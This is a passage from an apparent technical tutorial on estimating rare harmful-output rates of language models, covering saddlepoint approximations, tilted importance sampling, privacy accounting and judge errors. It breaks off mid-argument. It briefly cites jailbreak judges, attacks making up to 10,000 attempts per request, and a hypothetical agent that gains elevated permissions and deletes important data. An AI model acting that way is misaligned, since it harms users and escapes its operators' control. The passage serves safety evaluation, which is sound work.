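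A saddlepoint may also fail to exist even though K is finite for some positive θ. Lugannani and Rice discuss densities that combine an exponential with a power. If the density is proportional to e^(−x)/(1 + x)⁴ for positive x, K is finite up to θ = 1, but even the tilt at θ = 1 raises the mean only to ½. For any threshold a above ½, K'(θ) = a has no solution, so the formula cannot be applied.

### A failure with K known exactly

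Suppose that a chatbot's harm score is standard normal in almost every conversation, but that one conversation in a million puts it into a different mode, in which the score is normal with mean 8 and variance 1. Then

K(θ) = θ²/2 + log(1 − 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶e^(8θ)).

This K is exact, smooth and finite for every θ, and each threshold has exactly one saddlepoint. For a = 6, the true failure rate is 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from the second mode. The saddlepoint is θ = 1.743, with w = 4.045 and u = 7.173, and the Lugannani–Rice formula gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 14 times the true rate.

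The approximation is inaccurate here because the tilted distribution has two humps, one around 1.7 with 47% of the probability and one around 9.7 with 53%. The mean is 6, as intended, but almost no draws land near 6. A normal curve with the same mean and variance peaks in the gap between the humps and overstates the tilted density there by a factor of about 450. Averaging over the region above a reduces the error in the tail estimate but doesn't remove it.

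| Threshold a | Exact | Lugannani–Rice | Estimate ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 |
| 6 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 |
| 8 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.86 |
| 9 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.49 |

Between thresholds of 6 and 8, the true probability only halves, because the second mode forms a shelf in the tail. The approximation smooths out this shelf, so its estimate falls by a factor of 33. Martin found the same smoothing in a loan portfolio where one loan was 150 times the size of the median loan. The approximation overstated the risk below the step created by that loan, which he considered acceptable because the error was on the cautious side. The last two rows of the table show that the error isn't always cautious. At a = 9, the formula gives half the true failure rate.

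The Chernoff bound still holds, but it is very loose, at 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ for a = 6. The user can't tell from K, w or u that the sharper estimate has failed. K''(θ) is a hint, because it is 17 at the saddlepoint, while each mode has a variance of 1.

Someone who can tell the two modes apart can fix this by applying the formula to each mode separately and averaging the results, weighted by how often each mode occurs. The answer is exact here because each mode is normal. Martin recommends this method for loans that are independent once the state of the economy is fixed. For an AI system, this approach requires knowing that the rare mode exists and how often it occurs, which a sample of ordinary conversations may not reveal.

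### Privacy accounting

The conditions for the saddlepoint approximation do hold for at least one problem in machine learning, computing the guarantee that differential privacy provides. Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that nobody can tell from the result whether a given person's data were in the training set. At each training step, the developer limits the influence of every example and adds random noise. The guarantee, which has two parameters ε and δ, is that the probability of any possible result with the person's data is at most e^ε times its probability without them, plus δ. The same must hold with the two datasets exchanged. Developers want δ to be tiny, so computing it is a tail problem.

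The privacy loss L, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of what was observed, plays the role of the score. The losses add up over many training steps, and we can analyse the total as a sum of independent terms, so K for m identical steps is m times K for one step. The distribution of each term is known because the developer chose the noise. The required δ is the average of 1 − e^(ε−L) over losses above ε, a tail probability that gives more weight to larger losses.

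Alghamdi, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *The Saddle-Point Method in Differential Privacy*, compute it in three steps. They set

F(θ) = K(θ) − εθ − log θ − log(θ + 1),

find the positive θ where F'(θ) = 0, and return

δ ≈ exp(F(θ)) / √(2πF''(θ)).

The two extra logarithms come from weighting the tail and move the saddlepoint slightly. Without them, the equation for θ gives the tilt used by the moments accountant. This established method amounts to a Chernoff bound and overstates the privacy loss, while a plain normal approximation understates it.

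The experiments used 1% of the training data at each step, ran for 1,500 to 4,500 steps, and fixed δ at 10⁻¹⁵. The saddlepoint method recovered ε with a relative error below 0.1%. Existing numerical methods based on the fast Fourier transform had failed for δ below about 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹², depending on the implementation, because of limited machine precision. The saddlepoint calculation also takes no longer for thousands of identical steps than for one.

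But a privacy guarantee needs an upper limit, which even an accurate approximation doesn't provide. Alghamdi and colleagues derived a second version by replacing the tilted loss with a normal variable and bounding the error with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far a sum of independent terms can be from normal. This gives proven upper and lower limits on δ, but the approximations appear to be several orders of magnitude more accurate than these limits guarantee.

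## How does tilted importance sampling estimate the same probability?

Tilted importance sampling draws samples from the tilted distribution instead of approximating it with a normal curve, as the saddlepoint approximation does, so it works even when the tilted distribution isn't close to normal.

### The importance sampling identity

With C(y) again the judge's verdict on an output y, p is the sum of P(y)C(y) over all outputs. Choose another distribution Q, called the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by Q(y):

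p = Σ Q(y) × (P(y)/Q(y)) × C(y) = E_Q[w(y)C(y)], where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

This is the importance sampling identity, and w is the importance weight. The identity expresses p as an average over draws from Q, so the mean of wC over n such draws is an unbiased estimate of p. If Q makes a failure a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that the only requirement is that Q gives some probability to every failure that P can produce.

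The variance of one weighted draw is E_Q[w²C] − p². One of the two factors of w converts the average over Q back into an average over P, so E_Q[w²C] = E[wC]. Dividing by p² gives

relative variance per draw = (average weight of a real failure)/p − 1,

where a real failure is one drawn from the unmodified system. The relative error after n draws is the square root of this quantity divided by n.

The best possible proposal draws only failures, in the same proportions as the real system produces them. Every weight then equals p, so the variance is zero. Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, explains that this proposal is useless in practice because computing its weights requires p, the probability we want to estimate.

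### The tilted estimator

With the tilted distribution P_θ as the proposal, the weight is exp(K(θ) − θS). The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ exp(K(θ) − θSᵢ), summed over the draws with Sᵢ ≥ a.

For the sum of ten exponential variables, with θ = 2/3, each draw takes three steps:

1. Draw ten exponential variables with mean 3 instead of 1, and add them up to get S.
2. If S is below 30, record 0.
3. Otherwise record exp(10 log 3 − 2S/3), which is 59,049 × e^(−2S/3).

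The estimate is the average of the recorded numbers. A sum of exactly 30 is recorded as 1.22 × 10⁻⁴, which is the Chernoff bound. A sum of 38.2, the average among tilted failures, is recorded as 5.1 × 10⁻⁷.

The variance can be calculated exactly in this example. Integrating the weight over the original distribution gives E[wC] = (9/5)¹⁰ × P(S ≥ 50) = 4.50 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 7.9 per draw, so a relative error of 10% requires about 790 draws, compared with 14 million for direct sampling.

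### What an error in K does

The factor exp(K(θ)) is the same for every draw, so it multiplies the whole estimate. If the analyst's value of K(θ) is too high by δ, the estimate is too high by a factor of e^δ, however many draws there are. In the toy example, K(2/3) is about 11, so a 1% error in it changes the estimate by about 12%. In the earlier example, where the score is 100 once in a billion draws, taking K(0.3) to be 0 would make the reported failure rate about 10,700 times too low.

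A poor choice of θ is a less serious problem. It increases the estimate's variance but doesn't bias it, as long as K is correct at that θ.

If K is unknown, the same tilted draws can supply it, because the average of exp(−θS) over all of them estimates exp(−K(θ)). Dividing one average by the other gives what statisticians call the self-normalised estimator:

p̂ = Σ exp(−θSᵢ) over failing draws / Σ exp(−θSᵢ) over all draws.

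Self-normalised estimates are less accurate here because their denominator depends mostly on low scores, which tilting makes rare. In the toy example, the relative variance rises from 7.9 to about 366, so getting the error down to 10% takes about 37,000 draws. Owen shows that self-normalised estimators also have a minimum variance that no proposal can beat, unlike ordinary importance sampling. For a rare event, the best proposal produces the event in half its draws, and by his formula its relative variance is about 4 per draw.

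### Why the tilt belongs at the saddlepoint

One might expect that the more failures the proposal produces, the better. The toy example shows otherwise:

| θ | Draws that reach 30 | Relative variance per draw | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007% | 140,000 | 14 million |
| 0.5 | 7% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 2/3 | 46% | 7.9 | 790 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 23 | 2,300 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1,170 | 117,000 |

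At θ = 0.9, nearly every draw is a failure, but most have much larger sums than a typical failure under the original distribution. The tilted sums average 100, while 89% of the real failure probability lies between 30 and 33. Only about one draw in 900 falls in that range. More than half of 500-draw runs miss it completely, and those runs give estimates that average about a ninth of the true rate.

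Choi and Glynn (2025) describe this asymmetry in general in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. A sampler with too little tilting and too few draws finds no failures and returns zero, which at least looks suspicious. If the tilting is too strong, the sampler finds plenty of failures early on and returns a plausible number that is too low.

The saddlepoint strikes the balance for a simple reason. Every failure has S ≥ a, so for positive θ no failing draw can have a weight above exp(K(θ) − θa). The average weight of a real failure cannot exceed that either, which gives

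E[wC] ≤ p × exp(K(θ) − θa).

The right-hand side is p times the Chernoff bound, which is lowest at the saddlepoint. In the toy example the Chernoff bound is 17p, so the relative variance is at most 16. The saddlepoint minimises this upper limit rather than the variance itself. The variance is lowest at θ ≈ 0.674, but it is well under 1% lower there than at the saddlepoint, θ = 2/3.

The saddlepoint depends on the threshold a, so one set of draws does not estimate the probability equally well at every threshold. If we reuse the draws centred on 30 to estimate P(S ≥ 20), the relative variance is 8.0, about twice what a tilt centred on 20 would give. This increase in relative variance grows exponentially with the number of terms in the sum. *Uniformly Efficient Importance Sampling for the Tail Distribution* (Glasserman and Juneja, 2008) studies how to estimate the probabilities for a range of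 thresholds at once.

### Logarithmic efficiency

To judge a proposal in general, researchers consider a sequence of problems in which p shrinks to zero and ask how fast the cost grows. A proposal is logarithmically efficient if

log E_Q[w²C] / log p → 2 as p → 0.

The mean square of an estimate can't be less than the square of its mean, so E_Q[w²C] is at least p² and the ratio can't exceed 2. In direct sampling every weight is 1, so the mean square is p and the ratio is 1. If the ratio tends to 2 as p shrinks, the relative variance grows more slowly than any power of 1/p, and so does the number of draws needed for a given relative error.

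According to *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks*, Siegmund (1976) introduced the first algorithm with this property in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*. A sequential test keeps collecting data until a running total leaves a set interval. Siegmund wanted to estimate the small probability that the total leaves at the end it normally drifts away from. He chose the tilt at which K equals its value for the original data, so that the weight depends only on the final total, not on how long the test ran. He proved that this choice is asymptotically optimal as the far end of the interval moves farther away.

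For a sum with a fixed number of terms, the corresponding tilt is the saddlepoint. Sadowsky reports that it is the only asymptotically optimal tilt, and that he, Bucklew and Ney later showed that it is the only optimal choice even among all proposals that draw the terms independently from one distribution. *On large deviations theory and asymptotically efficient Monte Carlo estimation* (Sadowsky and Bucklew, 1990) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for efficiency when the score has several dimensions.

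In the toy problem with a threshold of 3m, the ratio is 1.82 for 10 terms, 1.97 for 100 and 1.995 for 1,000. Across these three cases, the number of draws needed for a 10% error rises from 790 to about 2,500 and then 8,000, while p falls from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴¹ and then to less than 10⁻³⁹³.

The number of samples needed still grows roughly like √m, because the Chernoff bound loosens by that factor. A stricter standard, bounded relative error, requires the relative variance to stay below a fixed limit however small p becomes. Dey, Juneja and Agarwal (2012) note that a single fixed tilt is only asymptotically efficient, while a tilt that adapts to the running total after each term can achieve bounded relative error.

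### Sampling compared with the saddlepoint formula

In the toy example, the Lugannani–Rice formula is off by 0.07% and takes a few operations. The tilted sampler would need about 16 million draws to be that accurate. Besides K, the sampler also requires a way to draw from the tilted distribution.

The sampler's error, unlike the formula's, shrinks with more computing. For the two-mode chatbot, the formula gave 14 times the true failure rate at a threshold of 6. The exact tilt of the chatbot's score distribution is a mixture of two normal distributions, which is easy to draw from. The relative variance is about 24, so 2,400 draws give the failure rate to within about 10%. The two modes that made the normal approximation inaccurate don't bias this estimate, because the sampler draws from the exact tilted distribution.

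The saddlepoint formula gives a first estimate with little computation. If the sampler's estimate is very different, that is a sign that one of them is wrong. Dey and colleagues combine the two methods, using simulation to estimate tail probabilities from their saddlepoint representation.

The sampler is unbiased, but a single run is less reliable when its variance is higher, and the analyst usually has to estimate that variance from the same draws.

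### A failure that the reported error hides

Drawing from the exact tilt of the chatbot's score required knowing that the second mode existed. Without that knowledge, or when exact draws are impractical, people tilt something more convenient, such as each input variable, and the limit on the weights of failing draws no longer holds.

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed problems in which a tilt recommended by large deviations theory performs worse than direct sampling, in some cases with infinite variance. In each of their examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

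We can show the effect with a single standard normal variable Z. Let failure mean Z ≥ 4 or Z ≤ −4.2. These two events have probabilities 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.33 × 10⁻⁵, so p is 4.50 × 10⁻⁵. The most likely failure is Z = 4, so the natural choice is to tilt Z to have mean 4. The weight is then exp(8 − 4Z).

About half of the tilted draws reach 4. After 10,000 draws, the estimate will be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a reported relative error of about 2%, but the true value is about twenty reported standard errors higher. The run misses the 30% of the failure probability that lies below −4.2, because a tilted draw lands there with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Increasing the run to a billion draws would shrink the reported error to 0.007%, but the estimate would stay close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

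The estimator is still unbiased. In about one in a trillion runs of 10,000 draws, a draw falls below −4.2 and gets a weight of at least 59 billion, so the estimated probability is several million or more. These impossible estimates make the long-run average correct. They also make the true variance about 80 billion times that of direct sampling, but a run without such a draw gives no sign of this.

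Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of draws needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the real failures from the proposal. This is 1/p for direct sampling. For the toy sum at the saddlepoint it is about 7, which is roughly where the estimate starts to be meaningful. For the two-sided failure the formula gives about 85,000, which is far too few, because the result assumes that the logarithm of the weight stays near its average across real failures, and in this case it falls in two widely separated ranges.

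*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that avoids this assumption. As the problem changes and n grows, the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if w/(np) tends to zero for a randomly chosen real failure. This means that no typical real failure can have enough weight to dominate the estimate by itself. Three tenths of the real failures here lie below −4.2, and making each one's share of the estimate small requires far more than 10¹⁵ draws.

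However, a huge variance does not always mean a bad estimate. Moving the second region out to Z ≤ −8 reduces its probability to a negligible 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The tilted sampler then gives the right answer for all practical purposes, but its true variance is still about nine million times that of direct sampling. Choi and Glynn analyse this case and argue that variance is the wrong way to compare proposals when the number of draws is limited. In their analysis, accuracy improves with more draws until the unexplored region becomes the main source of error, then stalls until the sample is large enough to reach that region. Whether the stall matters depends on how much probability lies in the unexplored region, which can't be determined from the sampler's output.

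### What effective sample size can reveal

The usual check on a set of weights is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size n_e equals the number of draws in the sums if all the weights are equal, and it is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. To estimate p, the sums should cover only the failing draws, so in direct sampling n_e is the number of failures. The toy run of 790 draws contains about 360 failures, with an effective sample size of about 89. Applying the same formula to all 790 draws gives a much smaller value, because a few low-scoring draws have very large weights. Those draws don't contribute to the estimate of p, so the smaller value would make the estimate look less reliable than it is.

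Effective sample size is useful for detecting a poor proposal distribution. In one example, Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. He first made every task four times as long on average. With 10,000 draws, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks whose delays hold up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%.

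The effective sample size cannot reveal a region that no draw has reached. In the two-sided example, 10,000 draws give an effective sample size of about 1,800, which looks adequate. This limitation is unavoidable because the estimated relative error is √(1/n_e − 1/n), so the effective sample size carries the same information as the reported error. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the sample variance is an inherently unreliable test of convergence. A simulation in R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance* shows that diagnostics based on the weights can look fine just before a single draw with a large weight ruins the estimate.

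### One tilt for each failure region

The remedy is to give each failure region its own tilt and draw samples from a mixture of the tilted distributions. Each tilt has its mean at a dominating point, the most likely point of its region. Sadowsky's definition also requires the region to lie entirely on the far side of a flat boundary that passes through this point at right angles to the direction of the tilt. No failure in the region can then have a larger weight than the dominating point. Sadowsky proved that, under mild conditions, a single tilt is efficient if and only if the region has a dominating point. Efficiency here covers both the variance and the higher moments that determine whether the reported error is stable. The two-sided failure has no dominating point as a whole, because −4.2 lies on the wrong side of the boundary at 4, but each half has one.

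For the example, draw Z from a normal distribution with mean 4 half of the time and with mean −4.2 the other half. The proposal is the average of the two densities, so the weight is

w = 1 / (½exp(4Z − 8) + ½exp(−4.2Z − 8.82)).

The relative variance is now about 5.5, so 550 draws estimate the whole of p to within about 10%. Direct sampling would need 2.2 million draws for the same accuracy. In *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, Chan and Lai (2007) used mixtures of tilted distributions to address the problem in Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples more generally.

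The denominator must contain both densities. Weighting each draw only by the tilt that produced it is also unbiased and saves computing the other density, but Owen notes that it has a higher variance. Here the increase is large enough to make the estimate useless. Each tilt still misses the opposite region, so the estimate settles at 2.25 × 10⁻⁵, half of the true value.

A mixture can only cover regions that someone has found. Owen mentions a study of electrical grids in which engineers could list about 5,000 failure modes in advance. In a neural network, finding the dominating points is itself a difficult search.

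A defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws from the original distribution, is a partial safeguard. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. Adding it to the single tilt at 4 reduces the variance from 80 billion times that of direct sampling to about three times. A run of 10,000 draws would still have only a 1.3% chance of containing a failure below −4.2. If one did appear, it would raise the estimate to more than twenty times p, an error the analyst would at least notice.

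## What can be tilted when harm is a yes-or-no judgement?

Tilting needs a number to act on, but many judges return only a verdict. The obvious fix is to use the verdict as the score, with S = 1 for a failure and S = 0 otherwise. Then exp(θS) equals e^θ with probability p and 1 the rest of the time, so

K(θ) = log(1 − p + p·e^θ).

The only unknown in this formula is p. Anyone who knows K at a single θ other than zero can solve for it:

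p = (e^K(θ) − 1)/(e^θ − 1).

Estimating K from ordinary draws doesn't help. The sample average of exp(θS) depends only on the fraction of failures, and solving for p gives back that same fraction, which is the estimate direct sampling already gives.

Drawing from the tilted distribution is no easier. Tilting on the verdict multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor, and at p = 10⁻⁵ a tilt of θ = 11.5 makes failures about half of all outputs. As θ grows further, the share of harmless outputs shrinks toward zero and the distribution approaches the ideal proposal described earlier, P(y)C(y)/p, which is the distribution of the system's outputs given that it fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that sampling from it is generally intractable. Drawing from the model and keeping only the failures takes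 an average of 1/p draws per failure kept. Even at θ = 11.5, keeping every failure and one in 100,000 harmless outputs takes about 50,000 draws per output kept.

A more ambitious idea is to score an unfinished answer by the probability that it will end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is circular too. Before the first token, the score is p itself. Computing it requires summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. A network could learn to predict the score, but it would need examples of failures, which occur on average once in every 1/p draws.

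### What a score has to do

The solution is to tilt on a graded score S and use the yes-or-no verdict C to define failure. The estimate is then the average of exp(K(θ) − θS)·C over tilted draws. It is unbiased for any score with a finite, known K(θ), so the choice of score affects only how many draws are needed. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and deletes important data. Progress towards that outcome has no natural scale, but the agent must issue a delete command to reach it, so a score for delete commands can guide sampling towards it.

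Let r(s) be the share of outputs with score s that are failures. Tilting preserves the mix of outputs at each score, so it can't change r(s). The expected share of failures among tilted draws is the average of r(S) over those draws, so it can't exceed the largest value of r. If r is largest at the highest scores, and only one in a thousand outputs there is a failure, no θ will produce more than one failure per thousand draws on average.

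Failures with low scores damage the estimate more than harmless outputs with high scores, which waste draws. Suppose S is standard normal and there are two kinds of failure. One happens whenever S reaches 4 (probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵), and the other happens with probability 10⁻⁵ regardless of S. Tilting with θ = 4 raises the first kind to half of all draws but leaves the second at one in 100,000. A run of 10,000 draws has a 90% chance of containing no failure of the second kind, in which case its estimate misses about a quarter of the total failure probability p. Yang and colleagues therefore require the score to be high for every important kind of failure, but allow it to be high for harmless outputs too.

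### Candidate scores

The most direct candidate for tilting is the judge's confidence. When the judge is a language model that answers "Yes" or "No", it computes a logit for each word. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, converts these logits into a probability of harm, q = P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)). The log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), are the difference between the two logits. Both q and the log-odds vary even among answers the judge considers harmless.

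Other judges use a rubric. The judge for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2,

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the two ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Every refusal scores exactly zero, however close the model came to complying. If a model refuses 99,999 times in 100,000, tilting leaves the relative probabilities of all those refusals unchanged, and K depends entirely on the remaining answer. The circularity returns, with the probability of not refusing in place of p.

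Reward models and toxicity classifiers give graded scores to all finished answers, but their scores for unfinished answers can be a poor guide for sampling. Liu and colleagues tested a method that copies promising partial answers and drops others, on a story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 10⁻⁵. When the toxicity score alone guided the method, its average estimate was 49.7% away from the reference value. When the story model's internal activations guided the early part of each answer, the error fell to between 1% and 4% in the best configurations.

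Some scores involve no judge at all. For Wu and Hilton's single-token failures, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the target token's logit minus the largest of the others. This margin describes only one next token. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, tilted a small story-writing model on the automated readability index, which is

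4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

and roughly matches the US school grade needed to read a text. The index is cheap and exact, which suits a test of the sampling method, but it doesn't measure harm. Dorman and colleagues add that if the quantity of interest is expensive to compute, one can tilt on a cheaper score that correlates with it.

### The same failures under a different scale

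Applying a strictly increasing function to both a score and its threshold leaves the set of failures unchanged but changes the tilt. For example, a judge might give two answers harm probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. Tilting on the probability with θ = 20 gives the second answer only 1.2 times the weight of the first, while tilting on the log-odds with θ = 1 gives it about ten times the weight. The log-odds therefore offer more guidance when nearly every answer looks harmless. However, they have no upper limit, so K may be infinite or depend on a handful of answers with harm probabilities very close to 1.

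The sum S of ten exponential variables shows how much the choice of scale can affect the number of draws needed. Tilting on the logarithm of S, at the saddlepoint θ ≈ 20.5, gives a relative variance of about 4.1 per draw, so a 10% error takes 410 draws, compared with 790 when tilting on S. The tilted sums have a standard deviation of 5.5 instead of 9.5, and fewer of them land far beyond the threshold of 30. Tilting on S² is impossible because the average of exp(θS²) is infinite for every positive θ. The yes-or-no verdict is the extreme case, a scale that assigns 0 to every sum below 30 and 1 to every other sum.

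### What judge errors do to a small rate

So far, p has been the rate at which the judge flags outputs. Now let p be the rate of outputs that really are harmful, and suppose that p = 10⁻⁵. A judge that detects 90% of harmful outputs and raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless ones flags outputs at a rate of

0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × (1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00101.

That is about a hundred times p, and fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are harmful. Missed detections lower the measured rate by only a tenth of p. To keep false alarms from adding more than 10% to the estimate, the judge could raise at most one per million harmless outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same asymmetry for content moderation. It also reports that false alarms there were rarely benign and mostly came close to breaking the policy, so an inflated rate still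 gives some information about what users see.

Neither heavier tilting nor more samples will remove this error. A sampler that treats the judge's verdicts as correct converges on 0.00101, and its reported error keeps shrinking.

Current judges are nowhere near one false alarm per million. Gao compared four of them with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 answers to harmful requests. The published precision and recall imply these rates:

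| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% |

The first is a classifier trained for the task, while the others are small general-purpose models with a short prompt that Gao did not tune. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, but these are shares of all 270 answers checked. Dividing the 10 false positives by the number of harmless answers and the 26 false negatives by the number of harmful ones gives about 13% for each.

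These tests used difficult material, so false alarms are probably much rarer on ordinary conversations. But tests this small could not confirm a rate of one in a million. By the rule of three, a judge with no false alarms on 326 harmless answers, the number in Gao's test, could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Overall agreement with humans is even less informative, since at p = 10⁻⁵ a judge that never flags anything agrees with them 99.999% of the time.

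Searching for high judge scores makes the problem worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged and found 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. The answers came from attacks on four models, and some attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Tilting on a judge's score selects answers in a similar way, so the tilted draws will over-represent answers that the judge overrates.

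### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model evaluations. If g is the measured rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

p = (g − f)/(d − f).

With exact inputs, this recovers 10⁻⁵ in the example. But taking f to be 0.0009 instead of 0.001 makes the answer twelve times too high, and taking it to be 0.0011 makes the answer negative. Getting p to within 10% requires knowing f to within about 0.1% of its value, which would take over a billion human labels. If people judged the model's outputs directly, with no automated judge, the same precision on p would take 10 million labels.

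Labelling only the flagged outputs requires far fewer labels. About 11,000 flagged outputs contain 100 that are really harmful, and the rate of detected harm is the flagged rate multiplied by the harmful share of flagged outputs. Direct sampling needs 11 million draws to produce that many flagged outputs. If a tilt makes half of all draws flagged, about 22,000 draws are enough, or somewhat more because the weights are unequal. The number of labels stays at about 11,000 unless real harm tends to score higher than false alarms. In that case, tilting also raises the harmful share, so fewer labels are needed.

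The labels must carry the importance weights, because the judge's error rates on tilted draws differ from those on ordinary ones. Let wᵢ be the importance weight of draw i, and let Cᵢ and Hᵢ be the judge's and the human's verdicts. Send each draw to a human with a chosen probability πᵢ, and let Aᵢ be 1 if it is sent and 0 if not. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ [Cᵢ + (Aᵢ/πᵢ)(Hᵢ − Cᵢ)].

The average of Aᵢ/πᵢ is 1, so on average the judge's verdicts cancel and only the human ones remain. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as every draw has some chance of reaching a human. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this principle on untilted evaluations. The method's statistical guarantees held even when the experimenters took about 8% of the cases and reversed the signal that all the judges relied on.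 Poor judges only increased the number of human labels needed.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) treats as a further layer of measurement. In the example, the flagged outputs include more than 100 false alarms for every harmful output. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, the estimate nearly doubles.

### Harm that the judge scores low

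The audit has little chance of finding harmful outputs that the judge doesn't flag. In the example, these are 10% of harmful outputs, or one in a million of all outputs. Tilting towards high scores makes them even rarer, so 22,000 tilted draws have about a 1% chance of containing one. As with the two-sided failure earlier, the estimator is unbiased, but almost every run misses this part of p.

Labelling ordinary unflagged outputs doesn't rule out missed harm either. If people check 1,000 of them and find no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 300 times p. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It concludes that a flagged rate near zero provides almost no information about the true rate.

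Such misses can be systematic. Gao took harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged and added a one-sentence refusal to the start of each. The three general-purpose models changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, even though the harmful text remained. If a chatbot sometimes apologises and then complies, tilting on such a judge's score would steer the sampler away from those answers.

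Mixing tilts on several judges' scores helps only if the judges miss different things. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges got wrong.

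## Can the cumulant generating function be estimated from ordinary samples?

The saddlepoint formula and the tilted sampler both need K, and nobody can write down K for a language model's harm score. The obvious substitute is to draw n ordinary outputs, score them, and replace the expected value in the definition of K with an average:

K̂(θ) = log[(1/n) Σ exp(θSᵢ)].

The empirical cumulant generating function K̂(θ) is the log of the average of e^{θX} over n ordinary samples of the score X. *Estimating large deviation rate functions* (Duffy and Williamson, 2015) traces this estimator to engineers who studied telecommunications traffic and, independently, to physicists who needed to estimate free energies. At any fixed θ where K is finite, K̂(θ) converges to K(θ) as n grows. But the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate rises steeply with θ, and rare failures require a large θ.

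### The slope cannot pass the largest score

Differentiating K̂ gives

K̂'(θ) = Σ Sᵢ exp(θSᵢ) / Σ exp(θSᵢ),

which is a weighted average of the observed scores. It therefore lies between the smallest and the largest of them, whatever θ is. If the threshold a is above the largest score in the sample, the saddlepoint equation K̂'(θ) = a has no solution. Every sample without a failure is in this position.

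As θ grows, the largest score, S_max, dominates the sum, and K̂ approaches the straight line θS_max − log n. Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014) call this the linearisation effect in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*. For an unbounded score, the straight part of K̂ is an artefact of the sample, because its slope is S_max, which would be different in a second sample.

The same straight line limits the Chernoff bound estimated from data. The largest draw alone makes K̂(θ) at least θS_max − log n. So for any threshold a up to S_max, θa − K̂(θ) is at most log n, and the estimated bound exp(−K̂*(a)) is at least 1/n. For any a above S_max, θa − K̂(θ) grows without limit as θ increases, so the estimated bound is zero. Direct sampling has the same gap between 0 and 1/n, since its smallest nonzero estimate is also 1/n.

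In the toy example, the largest of 1,000 sums is typically about 23, so a sample of that size gives no estimate for a = 30.

### Why estimating K costs as much as counting failures

More draws would eventually fix this, so the question is how many. Dividing the estimate of E[exp(θS)] by its true value gives

(1/n) Σ exp(θSᵢ − K(θ)).

Each term is the tilted probability of a draw divided by its original probability. Estimating K from ordinary draws is therefore importance sampling in reverse, with the original distribution as the proposal and the tilted one as the target. The result of Chatterjee and Diaconis applies directly, and the number of draws needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original. The rest of the argument is short:

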